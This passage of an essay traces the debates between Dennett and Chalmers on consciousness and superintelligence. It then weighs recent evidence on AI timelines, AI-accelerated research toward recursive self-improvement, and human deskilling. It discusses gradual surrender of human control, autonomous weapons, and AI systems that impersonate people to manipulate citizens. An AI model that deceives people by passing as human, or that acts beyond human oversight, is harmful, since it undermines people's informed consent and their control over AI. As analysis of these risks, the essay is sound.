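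Dennett's published response was "Welcome to Strong Illusionism" (2019). As the title suggests, he thought Chalmers had described the right view very well and ought to adopt it. Dennett accepted that people feel pain in the ordinary sense, in which pain makes them wince, worry and beg for it to stop, but he denied that pain has some further quality that would be left over once science had explained all of that.

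The meta-problem gives Dennett a better version of his 2012 challenge. Suppose surgeons replace Chalmers's own neurons with chips. At every stage he will still insist that there is an epistemic gap, and the organisation that the chips preserve will be enough to explain why. The challenge is now whether his belief in the gap has anything to do with there being one. Chalmers's parity reply doesn't address this, because it concerns whether the silicon brain is conscious. Chalmers answers that people are directly aware of their experiences and don't infer them from their own beliefs and reports, but Dennett would point out that the zombie twin says exactly the same.

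Chalmers had already accepted something like Dennett's diagnosis about personal survival. Most people feel that there must be a deep fact about whether they would survive being uploaded, beyond how the upload resembles them and is connected to them. In his 2012 reply Chalmers leaned towards the view that there is no such fact, and that special concern for one's own future may have no rational basis, though he finds this concern "impossible to abandon". Dennett wanted him to see the hard problem in the same way, as a conviction that persists even when there is no fact behind it. Chalmers does not accept this about experience, because he thinks we know it too directly to be wrong about it.

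## What did Dennett and Chalmers later say about superintelligence?

Dennett's 2012 warning about the internet was only a few lines long. In 2015 he expanded it into an essay for the website Edge, *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, and he kept returning to the subject for the rest of his life. He thought the singularity had the marks of an urban legend because it sounds just about possible and has a delicious punch line ("We'd be ruled by robots!"). He named Chalmers as one of its "illustrious converts", along with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He still didn't say which premise of Chalmers's argument was false, but he now explained how the nearer danger would come about.

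### Giving up control one step at a time

The process Dennett describes starts with small conveniences. It would be silly to do long sums on paper when a calculator is faster and hardly ever wrong, or to memorise train times that a phone can look up. A GPS device doesn't think, but it tracks its owner's location better than the owner does. Relying on each of these devices is sensible, which is why Dennett finds the process insidious.

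Dennett applies the same reasoning to more serious matters, such as medicine. He says some diagnostic systems are already more reliable than any human doctor. If IBM's question-answering system Watson is one of them, doctors will be morally obliged to use it, and a doctor who overrules it will risk a malpractice suit. He sees no field as clearly exempt. Practicing law or even science by hand could become a niche craft, like knitting sweaters by hand.

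Dennett had no objection to any of this as long as people didn't delude themselves about the machines or lose their own skills, but he doubted they would avoid either. People have credited computers with understanding since Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot Eliza, and anyone who overestimates a machine will be tempted to trust it with things it wasn't designed to do. Skills also fade without practice, so people could be helpless if the machines ever stopped working. Dennett thought that if the internet crashed, the panic could destroy society in a few days.

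Dennett concludes that the real danger is "basically clueless" machines with authority far beyond their competence. This doesn't fit his own medical example, in which the machine is the better diagnostician and the doctor is right to defer to it. In that case, the doctor may forget how to manage without the machine. Better machines reduce the problem of overtrust but make dependence worse, because users are right to trust a reliable machine and have little reason to stay in practice.

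Dennett also concedes more to Chalmers in the essay than he seems to notice. If machines take over most of science, they will presumably take over the science of building machines. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so his argument doesn't depend on whether the machines understand what they are doing.

Dennett came closer to disputing a premise in his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). In a passage that Maden (2024) quotes in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, he says that the task is "orders of magnitude larger and more difficult than the cheerleaders have claimed". This bears on Chalmers's first premise, that there will be AI within centuries. If the cheerleaders expect AI in 20 years, for example, a task ten times as large would take 200 years at the same rate of work, and the premise could still be true, but a task a hundred times as large would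 take 2,000 years, and the premise would be false. Dennett didn't say how many orders of magnitude he meant.

### The debate of 2019

In March 2019 Dennett and Chalmers debated superintelligence before an audience of more than 1,200 in Brooklyn. John Brockman, the literary agent who moderated the debate, published the transcript as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019). Chalmers opened with a short version of Good's argument. He didn't mention the proportionality thesis, and Dennett didn't ask about it. Dennett said he agreed with almost everything in Chalmers's opening except the emphasis.

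Dennett granted that conscious AI is possible in principle, since people are conscious and are "robots made of robots made of robots". But he said we are not going to see it. He compared it to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible to build, but which nobody will build even in a thousand years because it would be foolish and cost too much. He said the world already has plenty of conscious agents, and he thought the artificial ones would be less wonderful.

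Chalmers's original article already allows for this. In a footnote he divides defeaters into motivational ones, where nobody wants the thing enough, and situational ones, such as a disaster. Deciding not to build something because it would be foolish is a motivational defeater. Cost is harder to classify. Chalmers says a lack of resources might count either as a defeater or as a sign that people never had the capacity, in which case it would count against a premise. Besides, Dennett was talking about *conscious* AI, which the argument doesn't need. Later in the evening he agreed that a system can be very intelligent without being conscious in any interesting way.

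Dennett's comparison with a bridge is also hard to reconcile with his 2015 essay. Half a bridge across the Atlantic is useless, so someone would have to decide to pay for all of it. AI is more like a bridge that earns a profit from every extra metre. Dennett had argued there that people would accept each new step because it made sense on its own, and such steps could lead to an outcome they would never have chosen.

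Dennett wanted "smart tools" rather than "artificial colleagues". A colleague can be a co-author and take moral responsibility for a decision, and he thought AI was nowhere near that. He worried that people would hand major decisions to tools anyway.

Chalmers called this a beautiful vision but doubted that it was realistic. He pointed out that navigation software used to only show drivers the route, but then Tesla added a feature that let the car follow it, changing lanes and freeways as needed. He expected the same in war. An AI might at first only advise a soldier on targets, but an army in a serious conflict would let it fire once it was much faster and better than the soldier. Finance and science offer similar incentives. Dennett didn't deny this pressure, and said that if Chalmers was right that it would inevitably produce autonomous AI, "we're in for a very bad future indeed".

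Part of this disagreement was about the meaning of "autonomy". Dennett treated it as free will, which he didn't want to give to something that people can back up and restore after it is destroyed. Chalmers used it to mean only that a system has a wide range of goals and the power to achieve them, which he thought was enough to make it dangerous.

Keeping AI as a tool would not by itself prevent a singularity. Chalmers described Dennett's vision as one in which a superintelligent AI might tell people how to get to Mars or win a war. If a tool designs a better tool and a person only has to approve the plans, the series can continue as long as people keep approving. To stop it, people would have to refuse to build the next tool, which would be a defeater. Chalmers's point about incentives is a reason to think they are unlikely to refuse.

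### Counterfeit people

At the debate Dennett recalled Cog, a robot he had worked on at MIT in the 1990s, whose eyes followed visitors around the room. When one of his teaching assistants shook its hand, she screamed that it was alive, although the arm was clamped to a bench. Dennett concluded that it would be easy to convince people that robots are conscious and hard to convince them otherwise. He partly blamed the Turing test for encouraging designers to deceive, since a machine passes it by making people think it is human.

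Dennett proposed in his 2017 book that people who create or use an AI that impersonates a human should go to jail. After ChatGPT arrived, he made the same case more urgently in *The Atlantic*. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling "counterfeit people" the most dangerous artifacts in human history and saying he wants to outlaw both making them and passing them on. In another passage, which appears in the blog post *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), he argues that democracy depends on citizens who are informed and who consent. Systems that can pass for people, he warns, will let the most powerful companies and governments control citizens' attention and exploit their fears until they acquiesce in their own "subjugation".

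This goes further than his earlier warnings. In 2015 he worried that well-meaning people would trust their tools too much, and he later also worried that powerful people would use those tools on everyone else. Dennett, who died in April 2024, had made fun of the idea that robots would rule us, but he came to fear an almost equally complete loss of freedom that required no superintelligence.

### How their forecasts have fared

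In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040. In 2019 he still expected nothing near general human intelligence within 20 years, and no superintelligence within 50. In "Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?" (2023), he wrote that the models of the time probably weren't conscious but that their successors might be before long, whereas Dennett had said that we would never see such a thing.

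The best measurements of what AI can now do in AI research come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that the best models' horizons have reached several working days. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

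AI models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, though they rated the newest models' attempts as borderline, up from clearly inadequate a year before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Everyday work is also messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), a writer and investor, compared forecasts based on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the forecast lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

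Whether human-level AI has arrived depends on what one measures, but Chalmers already has good reason to be surprised. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that by some point in 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. If they are right, AI will have reached that level about 13 years before the end of the period in which Chalmers expected no human-level AI. He would have been wrong about the timing, but this wouldn't damage his argument, which allowed centuries.

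Dennett gave no dates, but in 2019 he said that Watson was a fraction of one percent of an intelligent, conscious AI, and that turning it into an autonomous agent would take "many person-centuries". He may have been right about the effort, but he was wrong to treat it as a reason not to expect agents soon. A thousand people do 70 person-centuries of work in seven years, and the AI industry employs far more people than that. Today's systems carry out long programming tasks on their own, so "basically clueless" describes them poorly, though this doesn't show that they are conscious.

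### Is AI now building better AI?

METR's staff examined internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI company, for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

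Good's mechanism begins with machines that help to build better machines, and this is strong evidence that they now do. The proportionality thesis is the stronger claim that their help keeps growing in step with their intelligence. After a single doubling, the pace of research could change in very different ways. Suppose AI has raised the pace from 1 to 2. If every new generation of AI doubles it again, it rises to 4, 8 and 16. If each generation adds only half as much as the one before, it rises to 2.5, 2.75 and 2.875, and never reaches 3. Research at nearly three times the old pace might still lead to superintelligence, but there would be no explosion.

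Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks an intelligence explosion into three links. Better AI does more research work, more research work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings show that the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The second could still fail if researchers run short of computing power for experiments. He became only a little more confident about the third. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but says it "could go either way".

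Testing the thesis directly would require measuring both how much more intelligent one system is than another and how much better it is at creating intelligent systems. An experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) roughly measured the second. METR randomly assigned people to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for training a model. People with Fable 5 did as well in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. That gain is more than proportionate if Fable 5 is 1.5 times as intelligent as Opus 4.6, but less than proportionate if it is three times as intelligent.

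Nobody knows which, because there is no agreed scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size. This applies even to METR's time horizon, which is measured in hours. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal ratios of hours are not equally hard to achieve. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The hours are also hours of human work, so Dennett's complaint that our measures of intelligence are anthropocentric applies to the most influential measure of AI progress.

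### Are people losing their skills?

Some evidence now supports Dennett's prediction about doctors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They looked only at examinations that doctors did without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the change took only months. But the study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, may explain part of the drop.

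Bastani and colleagues (2025) reported a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later unaided exam. They had failed to learn a skill, which is not quite the same as losing one, but a society that stops teaching a skill will eventually lose it.

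Both studies support the claim that people who lean on AI do worse without it. Dennett's larger claim, that this would make civilisation fragile, is as much an extrapolation as the step from a doubled pace of research to an intelligence explosion. It also depends on how people build the tools. Bastani and colleagues gave another group of students a version of the chatbot that offered hints instead of answers, and those students did about as well on the exam as the ones who had never used AI.
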